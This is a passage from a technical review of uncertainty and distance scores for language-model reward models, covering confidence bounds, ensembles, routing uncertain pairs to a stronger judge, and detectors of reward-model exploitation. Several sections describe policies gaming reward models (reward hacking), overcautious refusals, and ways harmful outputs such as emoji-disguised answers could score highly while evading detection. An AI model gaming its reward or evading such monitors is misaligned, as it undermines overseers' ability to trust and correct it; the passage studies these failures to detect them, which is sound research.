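where ρ is a small positive number. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted weights ŵ and the true weights w* satisfy

√((ŵ − w*)ᵀ S (ŵ − w*)) ≤ E, where E = C √((m + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + ρB²).

C is a constant that the proof leaves unspecified. The number γ is the smallest value that p(1 − p) can take, which is 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)). (The published statement has LB in the exponents, but the proof uses 2LB.)

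The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which limits the product of two vectors by their lengths, turns this into a limit for any pair:

|ŵ · d − w* · d| ≤ E √(dᵀ S⁻¹ d).

The left side is the error in the predicted reward gap. The square root on the right is the information-weighted distance with a different scaling. S leaves out the individual p(1 − p) factors, and the bound uses their worst case, γ, instead. If every training comparison is an even contest and ρ = 4τ/n, the square root equals u(d) times √n/2, so both distances rank pairs in the same order.

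The bound is too loose to use as an estimate of the error. With 4,096 features, evenly matched training contests and a largest possible gap of 4, it is at least about 1,800C times u(d). The bound rules out a large error in the gap for a pair close to the training data, but a distant pair may have no error at all. Even a small error can reverse the ranking of a pair with a small margin.

Zhu and colleagues also construct a case where ignoring the distance causes a lasting loss. Four responses have true rewards of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. All but one of the comparisons are between the first two. The other is between the second and third, and has a 27% chance of favouring the second, which is worse. If it does, the model learns to reward a feature that the two worst responses share, and can choose one of them over the best. More comparisons between the first two never correct this mistake, so the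 expected loss stays above 0.1 however many people make. A cautious rule that subtracts a multiple of the distance from each reward brings the loss towards zero as the number of comparisons grows.

### Pairs and single responses

The bound applies to differences between responses, while many distance scores apply to one response at a time. The two can give very different results, as Zhu and colleagues show with responses A = (1, 1) and B = (1, 0). The training data compares only A with B, so it tests only the difference (0, 1). With 100 even comparisons and τ = 1, M is diag(1, 26), and the difference has an uncertainty of 0.20. But A has an uncertainty of 1.02 on its own and B has 1.00, because no comparison has tested the first feature. That feature doesn't affect which response ranks higher, because both have the same value for it.

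The Bayesian reward model in *RewardUQ* uses single-response uncertainties, √(hᵀM⁻¹h), and leaves out the p(1 − p) factors to save computation. Each reward gets an interval, and a prediction counts as confident only if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. In Zhu and colleagues' example, this means adding the two uncertainties, 1.02 and 1.00, which makes the pair look ten times as uncertain as it is.

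The shared feature could represent the prompt. If the feature vector is the sum of a prompt part and a response part, h(x, y) = a(x) + b(y), then subtracting one response's vector from the other's cancels a(x). An unfamiliar prompt, such as one of LeVine and colleagues' translations, would make both responses look far from the training data but add nothing to the distance of the difference between their vectors.

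However, a reward model with such features would rank the same two responses the same way after every prompt, so it could not learn that a one-word answer suits a factual question but not a request for an essay. A useful model has to combine the prompt and the response, so an unfamiliar prompt can still change the ranking.

In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) build even the matrix from single responses, replacing the differences dᵢ with the feature vectors of all the preferred and rejected responses. This can make an untested difference appear close to the training data.

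Consider politeness alone, and suppose all 200 responses in 100 training pairs have a politeness of 1. The comparisons then provide no information about the weight on politeness, but the responses still add 200 to the politeness entry of Zhang and colleagues' matrix. If that entry starts at 1, a new response with a politeness of 1 gets a distance of 1/√201, or about 0.07, and one with a politeness of 0 gets a distance of 0. The information-weighted distance between these two new responses is 1, the same as before training.

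### Why an ideal ensemble gives the same answer

In the linear case, ensemble disagreement can be identical to distance. Suppose each member of a large ensemble draws its weights independently from the Gaussian cloud with covariance M⁻¹. The standard deviation of the members' predictions of a reward gap is then √(dᵀM⁻¹d), which is u(d). In the first worked example, it would be 0.20 on (1, 0) and 0.71 on (0, 1). Distance takes much less computation because it requires one model and one matrix rather than several models.

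Real ensembles can depart from this ideal even when the reward is linear. With fixed features and a penalty on large weights, training has one best solution, so members that differ only in their random starting points will all reach it and make the same predictions on every input.

*RewardUQ* avoids this with a penalty that pulls each ensemble member towards its own starting weights. In the linear case, if those starting weights have variance 1/τ, the spread of the predicted gaps is approximately √(τ dᵀM⁻²d). For the two pairs above, the spread is 0.04 and 0.50 instead of 0.20 and 0.71. The shortfall is largest where there is the most data, because all the members learn from the same noisy labels. Training each member on a different random sample of the comparisons would restore some of the missing variation.

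*RewardUQ* also warns that the arbitrary constants in rewards can inflate disagreement. If one ensemble member scores two responses 2 and 1 and another scores them 12 and 11, their scores for each response have a standard deviation of 7.1, although both members rate the first response better by 1. The framework therefore penalises rewards that are far from zero. Measuring disagreement about the gap between the two responses' scores removes the problem, because the constants cancel.

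So if distance and disagreement differ in practice, it must be because this ideal case doesn't hold: the ensemble has too few members, its members vary too little, or the reward isn't linear in fixed features.

### Where the bound fails

Suppose an answer of length ℓ has a true reward of ℓ − ℓ²/10, so that longer answers are better up to length 5 and worse after it. A linear model trained only on comparisons between lengths 1 and 2 will learn that longer is better. Answers of lengths 8 and 9 also differ by one unit, so after 100 even training comparisons the model's uncertainty about this pair is just 0.20. But the model ranks the pair wrongly, because the shorter answer is better.

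Measuring each response's distance separately would catch this error. The training lengths have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the new answers have Mahalanobis distances of 13 and 15. This is a good reason to use single-response distances despite their problems with shared features. Pair distance is enough on its own only if a given difference between responses has the same value everywhere.

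Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to reward functions that are nonlinear in their parameters, but the new bound has an extra term that depends on the curvature of the reward function. This term doesn't shrink as the number of comparisons grows, and they leave open how to remove it. Zhang and colleagues' bound for neural networks, which assumes an infinitely wide network, has a similar term. They drop it when comparing responses because it is constant, but it is only an upper limit on the remaining error, which could be large for one response and negligible for another.

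The features of most reward models also change during training. Liu and colleagues say the usual practice is to train the whole network on the comparisons, and they note that researchers have not fully studied how well local approximations like this one work for deep networks. A developer can compute M from the final features, but this calculation assumes the features were known in advance, so it leaves out any uncertainty about whether training found the right ones.

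Zhang and colleagues argue that the last layer is still the right place to look for errors, because language models learn broadly useful representations from large amounts of text, while the reward weights come only from the preference data. They cite experiments in which retraining just the final layer made networks much less dependent on misleading correlations, which suggests that the features already contained the information needed for a better answer. This argument is reasonable for errors in the weights, but it doesn't apply to distinctions that the features have lost.

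*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) illustrates that loss with three responses whose features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Annotators prefer the third response to the first in two-thirds of comparisons. If the model keeps only the first feature, these two responses become identical, with zero distance between them, so the model has to predict an even split. More comparisons cannot improve the prediction.

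Even with both features, the reward model can't match every preference. In the same example, annotators also prefer the first response to the second and the second to the third, each two-thirds of the time. To match these preferences, the first response would need a reward about 0.69 higher than the second, the second about 0.69 higher than the third, and the third about 0.69 higher than the first. That is impossible, because the three gaps must sum to zero. Preferences can form a cycle like this when a dataset combines people who prefer different things. As comparisons accumulate, u(d) goes to zero for all three pairs, but at least one prediction stays wrong.

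Dong and colleagues also tested representations of different sizes on real preference datasets. The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate size, because larger representations keep distinctions that smaller ones lose but also expose more of these contradictions.

### Low average error and high regret

Without assumptions about features, a low error on the training distribution guarantees very little. Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025) explain why in a LessWrong forum post summarising their paper. They measure a policy's regret, or how far its true reward falls short of the best possible, scaled so that the worst policy has a regret of 1. They ask when a low average error in the reward model guarantees low regret for a policy that maximises the learned reward.

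If every possible output has some chance of appearing in the training data, a small enough average error guarantees low regret. But the permitted error is proportional to the probability of the rarest output. If that probability is one in a billion, keeping regret below 0.1 requires an average error of at most about one ten-billionth of the reward's range. A reward model with any realistic average error can therefore still be badly wrong about a rare output. One example is a chatbot that learns to refuse dangerous requests. Harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space would hardly ever appear in training, so a reward model could score them highly without noticeably increasing its average error.

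The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy doesn't rule this out. The policy that maximises the penalised reward gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose β = 0.1 and the starting policy writes a particular bad response once in a million samples. If the reward model gives that response 2 points more than it gives every other response, the response's probability is multiplied by about 485 million relative to the others. The optimal policy will then write it 99.8% of the time. Yet if the training pairs were sampled from the starting policy, only about two in every million would contain it.

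This is a worst-case result. Fluri and colleagues prove that such a reward model can exist, and they acknowledge that deep learning usually does better than the worst case. They call their results weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use.

The proof allows the reward model to be any function, so the model can be wrong about one rare response and right about everything else. A reward that is linear in a modest number of features is much more constrained, because a mistake in one weight affects every response with that feature. This constraint lets Zhu and colleagues limit the error on responses that never appeared in training.

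The result for the emoji answers therefore depends on the features. If these answers have nearly the same features as ordinary harmful answers, the reward model should give them low scores too. If the emoji style has its own feature, which the comparisons never tested, the scores may be wrong, but the distance will be large. The dangerous case is a representation that places the emoji answers among harmless, playful messages, because the reward model would then score them highly and their distance from the training data would be small.

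## Do distance scores pick out the pairs that are ranked wrongly?

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the most direct test of whether a real reward model's features keep the distinctions that distance depends on. They built a distance-based uncertainty score into a reward model and found that the model ranked the most uncertain pairs less accurately on two benchmarks. On one of them, though, the score may mostly separate easy subjects from hard ones.

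### A preference model that measures distance

Xu and colleagues trained a preference model that takes a prompt and two responses together and outputs an estimate of the reward gap between the responses. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset of human comparisons. They gave the model each pair in both orders to avoid a bias toward the first response. The network's final hidden state, a vector h of 4,096 numbers, represents the whole pair.

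Their uncertainty score comes from the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), a method for making a single network's uncertainty reflect how far an input is from the training data. Spectral normalisation is meant to stop the network from giving very different inputs similar features, as happened with the classifier that could not tell dogs from cats. It caps the factor by which a layer can stretch a vector. Many networks consist of blocks that add a correction g(x) to their input x, giving x + g(x). If g stretches distances by a factor of at most c, two inputs that start a distance D apart end up between (1 − c)D and (1 + c)D apart. With c = 0.5, inputs 10 units apart stay at least 5 units apart. According to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), keeping different inputs apart in this way lets the output layer assign appropriate uncertainty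 to unfamiliar ones.

This guarantee often does not hold in practice. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) uses a cap of 6 for one image network, because a tight cap on its convolutional layers would reduce accuracy. Xu and colleagues normalised only the linear layer in the last block of their network, with a cap of 1. The lower limit (1 − c)D is then zero, and nothing constrains the earlier blocks. Two very different pairs can still end up with nearly the same features.

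The other component is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that assumes similar inputs have similar outputs. Its predictions are confident near the training examples and uncertain far from them. Comparing each new pair with every training pair would be slow, so SNGP approximates the process with random features:

φ(h) = √(2/4096) cos(Wh + b).

W and b are random and stay fixed during training. The approximation works because φ(h) · φ(h′) is close to exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2), a measure of similarity that equals 1 for identical pairs, 0.61 for pairs one unit apart and 0.01 for pairs three units apart. The raw prediction g is a weighted sum of the features in φ(h), and training adjusts the weights.

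After two passes over the training data, Xu and colleagues froze the network and made a third pass to compute M, the matrix behind the information-weighted distance, with φ(h) in place of the feature difference d and τ = 0.001. The uncertainty of a new pair is

u = √(1 + λ φᵀM⁻¹φ), with λ = 10.

The uncertainty u is at least 1 and grows with the pair's distance from the training pairs. The final prediction is g/u, so high uncertainty pulls the predicted gap towards zero.

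In the linear theory, comparing answers of lengths 1 and 2 made a model confident about lengths 8 and 9. The random features in SNGP remove this weakness, because SNGP would give the longer pair high uncertainty as long as h reflects length. The SNGP version was also nearly as accurate as a standard preference model, scoring 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench, compared with 87.7% and 68.7% for the standard model.

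### Why they score pairs

Xu and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a single reward is ill-defined because all of a prompt's rewards can be shifted by an arbitrary constant, so even unlimited comparisons would not determine which of many equivalent reward models training returns. A preference model estimates only the difference between two responses' rewards, which has one correct value, so uncertainty about it is well-defined.

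However, h represents the prompt and both responses together, so the prompt's effect can't cancel out as it can in the difference between two separate feature vectors. An unfamiliar kind of prompt can raise u even if the model compares the responses well. The score may therefore depend heavily on a pair's topic.

### Accuracy falls as uncertainty rises

Xu and colleagues tested the model on two benchmarks. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 pairs in four categories: chat, "chat hard" (trick questions and subtly different answers), safety and reasoning. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) contains 11,943 pairs built from 1,327 prompts about chat, maths, code and safety. Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer, both written in three styles. Pairing every right version with every wrong version gives nine pairs per prompt, and in some of them the wrong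 answer has the more appealing style.

Average uncertainty was higher on both benchmarks than on HelpSteer2 data, so the score detected the shift. But the model ranked 87% of RewardBench pairs correctly, compared with 79% of held-out HelpSteer2 pairs. Of those two datasets, the one with higher average uncertainty had the lower error rate.

Xu and colleagues sorted each benchmark's pairs by uncertainty and split them into ten equal groups. As expected, the more uncertain groups tended to have lower accuracy. The p-values for the rank correlation were below 10⁻²⁹ on RewardBench and 10⁻¹³⁶ on RM-Bench. These are strong evidence that a relation exists, but they don't measure its strength, because a weak correlation across thousands of pairs also gives a tiny p-value. On RM-Bench they also overstate the evidence, because the nine pairs from each prompt are not independent.

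The p-values allow a rough estimate of the correlation's strength. If the test counted each pair as one observation, p-values near those limits correspond to a Spearman correlation of about −0.2 on both benchmarks. Given the model's error rates, that implies an AUROC of about 0.68 on RewardBench and 0.64 on RM-Bench. A wrongly ranked pair would have higher uncertainty than a correctly ranked one about two times in three.

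### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

To test whether the score is useful in practice for choosing which pairs to judge again, Xu and colleagues sent every pair above an uncertainty threshold to DeepSeek-R1, a large language model that reasons at length before choosing the better response. They compared this with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The last column divides the rise in accuracy from uncertainty routing by the share of pairs routed.

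| Benchmark | Pairs routed | Accuracy, routing by uncertainty | Accuracy, random routing | Gain per routed pair (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% | – |
| | 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 36 |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 21 |
| | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 14 |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 10 |
| | All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 5 |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% | – |
| | 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% | 35 |
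| | 10.8% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 33 |
| | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 32 |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 32 |
| | All | 88.1% | 88.1% | 20 |

Routing pairs to the judge by uncertainty beat random routing at every threshold. Routing the most uncertain 9.2% of RewardBench pairs raised accuracy by 1.9 points, or about 21 more correct rankings per 100 pairs routed, compared with 5 per 100 for pairs chosen at random. These figures are approximate because both benchmarks average over categories of different sizes.

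The score put the pairs in a useful order throughout RewardBench, but on RM-Bench it separated the most uncertain 44% from the rest and did little to order the pairs within that 44%. As the threshold fell on RewardBench, each added group gained less. The 58 most uncertain pairs gained 36 points each, the next 216 about 17, the next 445 about 9 and the next 551 about 5, while the remaining 1,715 would have gained only about 1. On RM-Bench, the corresponding groups gained 35, 33, 31 and 30 points, and the remaining 56% of pairs would have gained 11.

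A gain also depends on the judge. It equals the share of routed pairs where the judge corrects an error minus the share where it reverses a correct ranking, so the reward model's error rate on routed pairs must be at least as high as the gain. On RewardBench, that error rate is at least 21% at the 9.2% threshold, compared with 13% for the whole benchmark. On RM-Bench, the gains of 32 to 35 points are barely above the model's overall error rate of 32%. They could arise even if the uncertain pairs were hardly more error-prone than average, provided the judge was especially good at ranking them.

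Xu and colleagues also used the router to train policies, but the benefit was too small to measure reliably. Without routing, the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, was 28.1%. With about 9% of comparisons routed, it was 28.9% for uncertainty routing and 27.7% for random routing. The confidence intervals extended about 2 points either way.

### Errors or subjects?

The gain on RM-Bench may be flat because the score selects subjects in which the judge, DeepSeek-R1, is much stronger than the preference model. The judge's advantage varies greatly by subject.

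| RM-Bench subject | Pairs | Gain from sending every pair to the judge (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4,761 | 36.2 |
| Code | 2,052 | 33.6 |
| Chat | 1,161 | 9.7 |
| Safety | 3,969 | 0.8 |

Routing pairs by subject would have been roughly as useful as routing them by uncertainty. A router that chose at random from the non-safety pairs would gain about 32 points per routed pair, and one that chose at random from maths and code would gain about 35. If every pair counts equally, routing by the SNGP score gained about 25 points at the strictest threshold and about 34 at the other three.

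The same is true of the correlation with errors. The preference model misranked about 9% of safety pairs and 41% of the others, so pairs outside safety made up 90% of its errors but only 57% of its correct rankings. A score based only on whether a pair was about safety would have an AUROC of 0.67, slightly above the 0.64 that the p-value implies for SNGP. Pooling subjects creates the same problem as pooling familiar and shifted data, described earlier.

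The RewardBench results are harder to explain this way. Sending every pair to the judge gained 12.0 points in chat hard and 6.9 in reasoning. Routing by the score at the 9.2% threshold gained 3.0 and 3.7 points in those categories. To match those gains, a router choosing at random within each category would have had to send a quarter of the 456 chat-hard pairs and just over half of the 1,431 reasoning pairs, or about 880 in total, whereas routing by the score sent only 274 pairs in the whole benchmark.

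That estimate assumes the judge helped equally across the reasoning category. Lambert and colleagues weight maths and code equally there, although there are more than twice as many code pairs as maths pairs. If all of the judge's gain was in maths, random selection would need about 350 pairs, still more than 274. So on RewardBench the score found correctable errors within categories. It may have done this partly by picking out particular sources, since Lambert and colleagues built the four categories from 23 subsets.

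The same calculation gives a much weaker result for RM-Bench. Random selection within each subject would need about 5,360 pairs to match the score's gains in chat, maths and code at the 44.1% threshold. The score routed 5,270 pairs, including at least 60 about safety. Xu and colleagues don't give the numbers by subject, but unless many more of the routed pairs were about safety, the score was hardly better than chance within chat, maths and code.

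Xu and colleagues report that uncertain pairs took the judge longer. With 24% of RewardBench routed to the judge, the evaluation took 540 seconds when pairs were chosen by uncertainty and 361 when they were chosen at random. They infer that the uncertain pairs were harder. But a reasoning model would probably also spend longer on maths and code than on safety, so the uncertain pairs could have taken longer because more of them were maths and code. A better baseline would choose the same number of random pairs from each subject as the uncertainty score does.

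### The missing comparisons with confidence and ensembles

The model's own confidence is a harder baseline to beat than random routing. It depends on the size of the predicted gap and requires no extra computation. In the linear theory, the best signal of a ranking error is the predicted gap divided by its uncertainty. Xu and colleagues' model computes a similar ratio, g/u, but their router uses only u.

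They left out the gap on purpose because they think a small gap reflects aleatoric uncertainty, which a judge can't do much to reduce. That is a good reason when the choice is a matter of taste, but it is less convincing on these benchmarks, where the better response usually has a checkable advantage. Liu, Yao and colleagues labelled the maths responses with answer keys and the code with unit tests. A small gap on such a pair probably means that the preference model can't identify the correct answer, and DeepSeek-R1 often can.

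There is some evidence that confidence would do well. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, asked a 14-billion-parameter language model to choose between responses A and B, and measured its confidence as

|log P(A) − log P(B)|.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, confidence equals the size of the predicted reward gap. Accuracy rose steadily with confidence on all three training datasets. The paper then introduces a judge that answers immediately when its confidence is at least 5 and otherwise writes out its reasoning before choosing again.

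| Benchmark | Always answers at once | Reasons only when unsure | Always reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 90.5% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| RM-Bench | 74.8% | 81.9% | 84.2% |

Reasoning only when unsure kept about four-fifths of the improvement on RewardBench and three-quarters on RM-Bench. These figures can't show whether confidence beats distance, because Zhu, Xu and colleagues used a larger model and different training data, and measured computation in tokens written instead of pairs reconsidered. They also didn't compare their rule with random selection. But confidence is clearly a serious alternative, and a distance score is worth the added complexity only if it finds errors that confidence misses.

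Xu and colleagues did not test an ensemble either. They preferred SNGP because it needs only one model and one evaluation per pair. But according to the review of uncertainty methods, SNGP does not capture uncertainty about which of the possible solutions training will reach. An ensemble samples some of those solutions, so it might flag errors that SNGP misses.

### Other evidence on individual errors

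Few other studies compare feature distance with individual ranking errors on a fixed dataset. Many compute a suitable score but use it for other purposes. Several use the Laplace approximation, which treats the plausible weights as a Gaussian distribution around the fitted ones, as in the derivation of information-weighted distance. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies it to a reward model's last layer to choose which pairs people should label. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies it to a small set of added weights and lowers the rewards of uncertain responses. Either score could be tested against ranking errors, but success at choosing labels or training policies is only indirect evidence that it would predict them.

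*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) comes closer, with a reward model that learns a variance for each reward. The paper compares the model's uncertainty on RewardBench's chat pairs with its uncertainty on five specialised datasets, and reports that two ensemble-style alternatives gave nearly uniform uncertainty across all of them. This tests whether uncertainty detects a shift in the data, not whether it picks out the pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

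Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, use Euclidean distance. They group examples labelled for qualities such as harmlessness and correctness, and compute each group's centroid in the reward model's feature space. If a new response is close to the centroids for harmlessness, they infer that its reward depends heavily on whether it is harmful. They describe the method as a reliable measure of confidence in a reward, and report that using it improved a policy's win rate by 5.2 points. But the centroids come from the labelled examples, so a response can be close to one without resembling anything in the reward model's training data.

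A different distance, the one between the two responses in a pair, may even point the other way. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) shows that this distance affects how much a reward model learns from a mistake. In Bradley-Terry training, the update to the reward weights is proportional to

(1 − σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))) · (h(preferred) − h(rejected)).

If two pairs are misranked by the same amount but the responses in one are ten times as far apart, that pair produces an update ten times as large. Reasoning pairs had the smallest distances, because a correct solution and a flawed one can look very similar. They received the weakest corrections, although they are often the hardest pairs. Information-weighted distance also shrinks as the two responses get closer, so it could mark these pairs as safe.

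Some detectors use a reward model's internal representations without measuring distance. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It finds a pattern in these features that separates unstable preferences from stable ones. But detecting instability isn't the same as detecting errors, because a reward model's stable preferences can also be wrong.

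The most direct error tests outside preference pairs concern process reward models, which score the steps of a solution as a language model writes it. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) trains one to predict both the chance μ that a step is correct and a concentration κ, which is higher when that estimate is more reliable. It then looks for wrong steps with the score

μ − 0.5 √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1)).

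The score combines a prediction, μ, with its reliability, κ. When μ is 0.8, the score is 0.70 if κ is 3 and 0.75 if κ is 15, so a less reliable estimate makes a step look more suspect. Testing the score on labelled steps does measure error detection, but we can't tell from its success how well reliability alone identifies errors. Also, κ is learned rather than measured as a distance.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, identify an error that distance from the training text could never reveal. Their process reward model estimates the chance q that a policy will reach the right answer from a partial solution. That chance depends on which policy continues the solution. If policy 1 produced the training labels and policy 2 is now in use, the error in the model's estimate r is

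r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

The first part is the reward model's own error, and the second is the mismatch between the policies. Suppose the strong policy that produced the labels finishes a partial solution correctly 90% of the time and a weaker policy does so 50% of the time. A reward model that predicts 0.88 is off by only 0.02 for the strong policy but overrates the weaker one by 0.38. The 0.38 error would be the same even if the partial solution were in the training data, at a distance of zero.

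Qiao and colleagues measured both parts. To isolate the first, they kept the policy that had produced the labels and tested the reward model on familiar problems and on a geometry dataset left out of training. Errors were centred on zero for the familiar problems and were substantially larger for the geometry dataset. To measure the second, they switched to a weaker policy and estimated its chance of success by sampling 16 continuations of each partial solution. The reward model overestimated that chance even on a familiar dataset, and overestimated it more on an unfamiliar one.

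These results compare whole datasets, so they show that accuracy falls on unfamiliar problems but not that any score identifies the individual errors. Qiao and colleagues correct the rewards with an ensemble, giving more weight to members that seem reliable for the partial solution being scored and to members that predict lower rewards. This reduced the average calibration error across four benchmarks from 0.257 to 0.186. Favoring members that predict lower rewards lowers the estimates overall, so it can offset overrating without detecting where it occurs.

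## Does distance flag the outputs that a policy learns to exploit?

A policy that exploits a reward model finds outputs that the model overrates, and these can be too rare to affect results on a fixed test set. Suppose a reward model greatly overrates one kind of response, which makes up 1% of a policy's samples. The flaw hardly affects the model's accuracy on random outputs, but best-of-N with N = 512 will find at least one such response 99.4% of the time and choose it. If a detector removes 90% of these responses, best-of-512 will still choose one 40% of the time. A detector therefore has to be far more reliable to prevent best-of-N from choosing overrated responses than to do well on a benchmark.

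Three studies have tested distance when outputs are optimised against a reward model. Miao and colleagues look for outliers in their own reward model's features during reinforcement learning. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) penalises atypical responses in best-of-N sampling. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) checks whether each token (a word or part of a word) in a response is plausible given the reward model's training data.

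| Study | Measure | Reference set | Sign of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Mahalanobis distance between compressed features | The supervised model's outputs | GPT-4 finds a known bad pattern |
| Yu and colleagues | Error in predicting the reward model's features | The policy's own answers to maths problems | The chosen answer is wrong |
| Dai and colleagues | Presence of implausible tokens | The reward model's training data | A gold reward model disagrees |

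### Outliers among compressed features

Miao and colleagues' reward model discards information irrelevant to preferences by means of an information bottleneck, a training method that charges for the information a representation keeps. An encoder turns each prompt and response into a Gaussian distribution over a short vector, typically of 128 numbers. A small network then computes the reward from a sample of that distribution. Training minimises

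−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) + β · (K(preferred) + K(rejected)).

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty. K is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the response's distribution and a standard Gaussian, which is the same for every input and so carries no information. A coordinate with mean m and standard deviation v adds

½ (m² + v² − 1 − ln v²)

to K. This is zero for pure noise, with m = 0 and v = 1, and 3.8 for a precise value such as m = 2 and v = 0.1. At the recommended β of 0.1, the precise coordinate costs 0.38, so it has to improve the preference predictions by more than that to be worth keeping.

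In principle, an odd topic should barely affect the compressed vector, while anything that bears on preferences should still show. An outlier would then be unusual in a way that matters for quality. The test for outliers has four steps:

1. The supervised model, before any reinforcement learning, writes a set of responses. The encoder converts them to vectors, and the researchers compute the mean and covariance.
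2. For each response from the policy being trained, they compute the squared Mahalanobis distance from that mean.
3. If the supervised vectors are Gaussian, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution. With 128 coordinates, the average is 128 and only 1% of values exceed 168. The test flags any response above the 1% threshold.
4. The share of flagged responses serves as a warning for the whole training run.

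Miao and colleagues applied the method to four language models, Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with prompts from fifteen datasets. They trained each model with reinforcement learning, and GPT-4 labelled each of the resulting responses as exploiting or normal. For every model and dataset, the exploiting responses had much larger Mahalanobis distances than the normal ones, and the normal ones overlapped with the supervised model's outputs. This is stronger evidence than a rise in average distance, because both groups of responses came from the same trained policy.

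The separation depended on the type of distance. On one model and dataset, Euclidean distances for exploiting and normal responses overlapped heavily, and cosine distances were close to zero for almost all responses. Exploiting responses evidently differ in directions where supervised outputs hardly vary. For example, 127 coordinates might have a standard deviation of 1 and one a standard deviation of 0.05. Moving a response by 1 unit in that last coordinate raises its squared Mahalanobis distance by 400, but raises its squared Euclidean distance only from about 127 to 128, well within the ordinary variation.

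The separation also depended on the bottleneck. In the features of a standard reward model, outliers were scattered and did not reliably mark exploitation. A developer therefore can't apply this test to an existing reward model and has to train a bottleneck model as a monitor. The policy can still train against a standard reward model, because when a policy exploited one, its bad outputs also stood out in the bottleneck model's features.

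*InfoRM* (2024), an earlier version of this work, used Euclidean distance with some success. It clustered the policy's outputs and summed the distances from each cluster's centre to the nearest supervised output, weighted by cluster size. On one dataset, the total jumped between 600 and 700 training steps. This is consistent with the later result for Euclidean distance, because a whole cluster can move away from the supervised outputs even if distance from the overall average separates individual responses poorly.

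### Weaknesses in the test

GPT-4's labels are a limited guide to exploitation. The instructions given to GPT-4 listed three faults: severe repetition, overcautiously refusing a harmless request, and straying far from the question. In one labelled example, a user asked what soil suits a cactus. The policy answered, then added advice on moving succulents outdoors.

These are real failures, but GPT-4 identified them without seeing the reward. A rambling answer therefore counts as exploitation even if the reward model scored it low, while a concise, relevant falsehood counts as normal even if it scored high. The experiment shows that distance flags repetitive, evasive and off-topic text, but simpler measures might also do this. For example, policies trained against the standard reward model wrote much longer responses, but Miao and colleagues did not compare distance with response length or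 a count of repeated phrases.

They also did not compare the distance with the reward itself, which is computed from the same compressed vector. If the reward is roughly a weighted sum of the vector's entries, a response whose reward is z standard deviations above the supervised average must have a squared Mahalanobis distance of at least z². With ordinary variation in the other 127 directions, a reward 6.4 standard deviations above average is enough to trigger the test. When a policy trains against the bottleneck model, a large distance may therefore partly reflect the policy's very high rewards.

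The 1% threshold is only approximate. Because real features are not Gaussian, the researchers discard supervised outputs that lie outside a high-probability region before running the test. These are ordinary responses from the supervised model, but many would probably fail the test. If the filter removes 5% of outputs, for instance, the true false-alarm rate could be about 5% instead of 1%. Measuring the share of outliers among new, unfiltered supervised outputs would give a proper baseline.

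The researchers also apply a mapping to the compressed vectors that preserves local structure, which they say makes responses that exploit the reward model easier to distinguish. This is reasonable for a monitor, but the bottleneck alone may not separate those responses as clearly.

The most important missing result is a detection rate. Miao and colleagues plot the separation for all four models and fifteen datasets, but neither the main text nor the appendices give an AUROC or the share of exploiting responses that the test catches. Distributions that look well separated in a plot could give a detection rate of 90% or 99.9%, and that difference would matter greatly against best-of-512. A gold reward would also provide better labels than GPT-4's list of faults. *InfoRM* used a gold reward to show that the bottleneck improved policies, but relied on GPT-4 to identify the exploiting responses.

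### A penalty for untypical answers

Yu and colleagues avoid the problem of labelling exploitation by using questions with known answers. Their method reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for reaching states it cannot predict. The method instead penalises responses whose features are hard to predict.

They start with a reward model from OpenAssistant and take its internal representation at the tenth layer, T(x, y), for prompt x and response y. A second, smaller network, P(x, y), learns to reproduce that representation. Its training examples are answers that the policy, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote to the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The error

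α(x, y) = ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

should be small for typical answers and large for untypical ones. After putting the reward and the error on the same scale, they choose the candidate with the highest value of

(1 − λ) r(x, y) − λ α(x, y).

With λ = 0 this is ordinary best-of-N, and with λ = 1 it ignores the reward and picks the most typical answer.

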